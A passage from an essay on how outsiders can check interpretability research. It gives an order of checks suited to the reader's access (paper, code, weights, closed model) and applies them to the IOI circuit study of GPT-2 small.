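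Better methods, which some propose as an alternative to adding statistical requirements, would reduce the number of errors, but readers would still need a way to detect those that remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies.

### An order of checks

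An outsider can check a study without waiting for new standards. The most efficient order is to start with whatever is already available, then move on to checks that need more access or computing.

A reader who has only the paper can start with the main claim in the abstract, find the experiment that supports it, and check whether the claim covers more models, tasks or prompts than the experiment did. The next things to check are the number of prompts and seeds behind each important result, the controls, and how the authors chose their examples. If there is a conference checklist, the reader can follow each "Yes" to the section it names. A reviewer with little time can stop here if the claim is broader than the experiment, because rerunning the same experiment would not test the cases it left out.

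A reader **with the code** can compare it with the text before running anything, by listing the paper's experiments and looking for each one in the files. The lines that select the data are worth reading because a limit, such as using only the first 20 examples, is easy to spot there. The reader can also check that any validation step actually runs the network, and then rerun the main result. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per output. Most of those outputs came with a written plan and a code walkthrough, so an ordinary repository may take longer.

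A reader who has the model's weights can first confirm that the corrupted prompts change the model's behaviour but still read like natural text, as Lan and colleagues recommend for activation patching. The reader can then change one setting at a time, so that any difference in the results has a clear cause. Good settings to start with are the kind of ablation or the metric for a circuit, and the training seed for an SAE.

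Lan and colleagues illustrate why the metric matters with an invented audit of a model that flags signs of a heart attack. The auditors reproduce the main plots, which use the probability of the label "urgent". They then recompute the results as the difference in logits between "urgent" and "not urgent" and find that several components that had looked important have no effect or the opposite effect, which rerunning the original code would not have revealed.

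After changing a setting, someone checking a study should add a null control that fits the claim, then write new prompts and decide what would count as success before running them. These checks take anywhere from one extra pass through the network, for some probe controls, to hours of training for a new SAE.

**With a closed model**, the reviewer depends on the developer's help and can make three requests:

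- **Logs of the original runs.** These can show whether the experiments took place and how many the paper left out. But the developer decides which logs to release.
- **A new run on the reviewer's prompts.** This is a better test of whether the result generalises, especially if the reviewer fixes the scoring rule in advance and asks for every output.
- **A version of the study on an open model.** This lets anyone check the method, though not the claim about the closed model.

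The run on new prompts is usually the most informative, because it tests the original model and the developer cannot choose the examples. It would also give outsiders a way to verify the results, as NeurIPS expects for closed models. A developer who cannot release internal activations could still return the scores.

### The order applied to the IOI study

GPT-2 small is public and Wang and colleagues released their code, so an outsider can go through every stage except the one for closed models. Other researchers have already done much of the work:

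| Access | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Claim and test | One network and 15 templates, which suits a claim about GPT-2 small but not one about language models in general |
| Paper | Sample sizes | 100,000 prompts for the main average, no figure for the ablation averages |
| Paper | Controls | Completeness tests with the worst case reported, some other checks omitted for lack of time |
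| Code | Comparison with the text | About seven examples per template in the ablation averages, according to Miller and colleagues |
| Code | Main result | 89.5% on newly drawn prompts in the test by Nainani and colleagues, compared with 87% in the paper |
| Weights | One changed setting | A median score well over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated single connections |
| Weights | Null control | A comparison with at least 29 random circuits of the same size, which would be most informative if the circuit failed |
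| Weights | New prompts | 1.285 times the full network's logit difference when Nainani and colleagues repeated Mary's name |

Lan and colleagues describe another test, which a researcher posted as a comment on an online forum. The researcher used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should not matter. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. This is weak evidence against the circuit, because the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Still, a reader of the published paper would not know about the test.

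A reviewer with these results could accept that the named heads account for much of the model's performance on the original kind of prompt. The main number is close to reproducible, and the paper reports evidence that the circuit is incomplete. The reviewer should ask the authors to add the size of the ablation averages and to report scores for single connections beside the 87%. The abstract should also state that the circuit covers the choice between two names in these templates.

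If OpenAI had kept GPT-2 small closed, an outsider could still have found the small ablation averages by reading the code, but would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to get the scores for single connections and for the new prompts.
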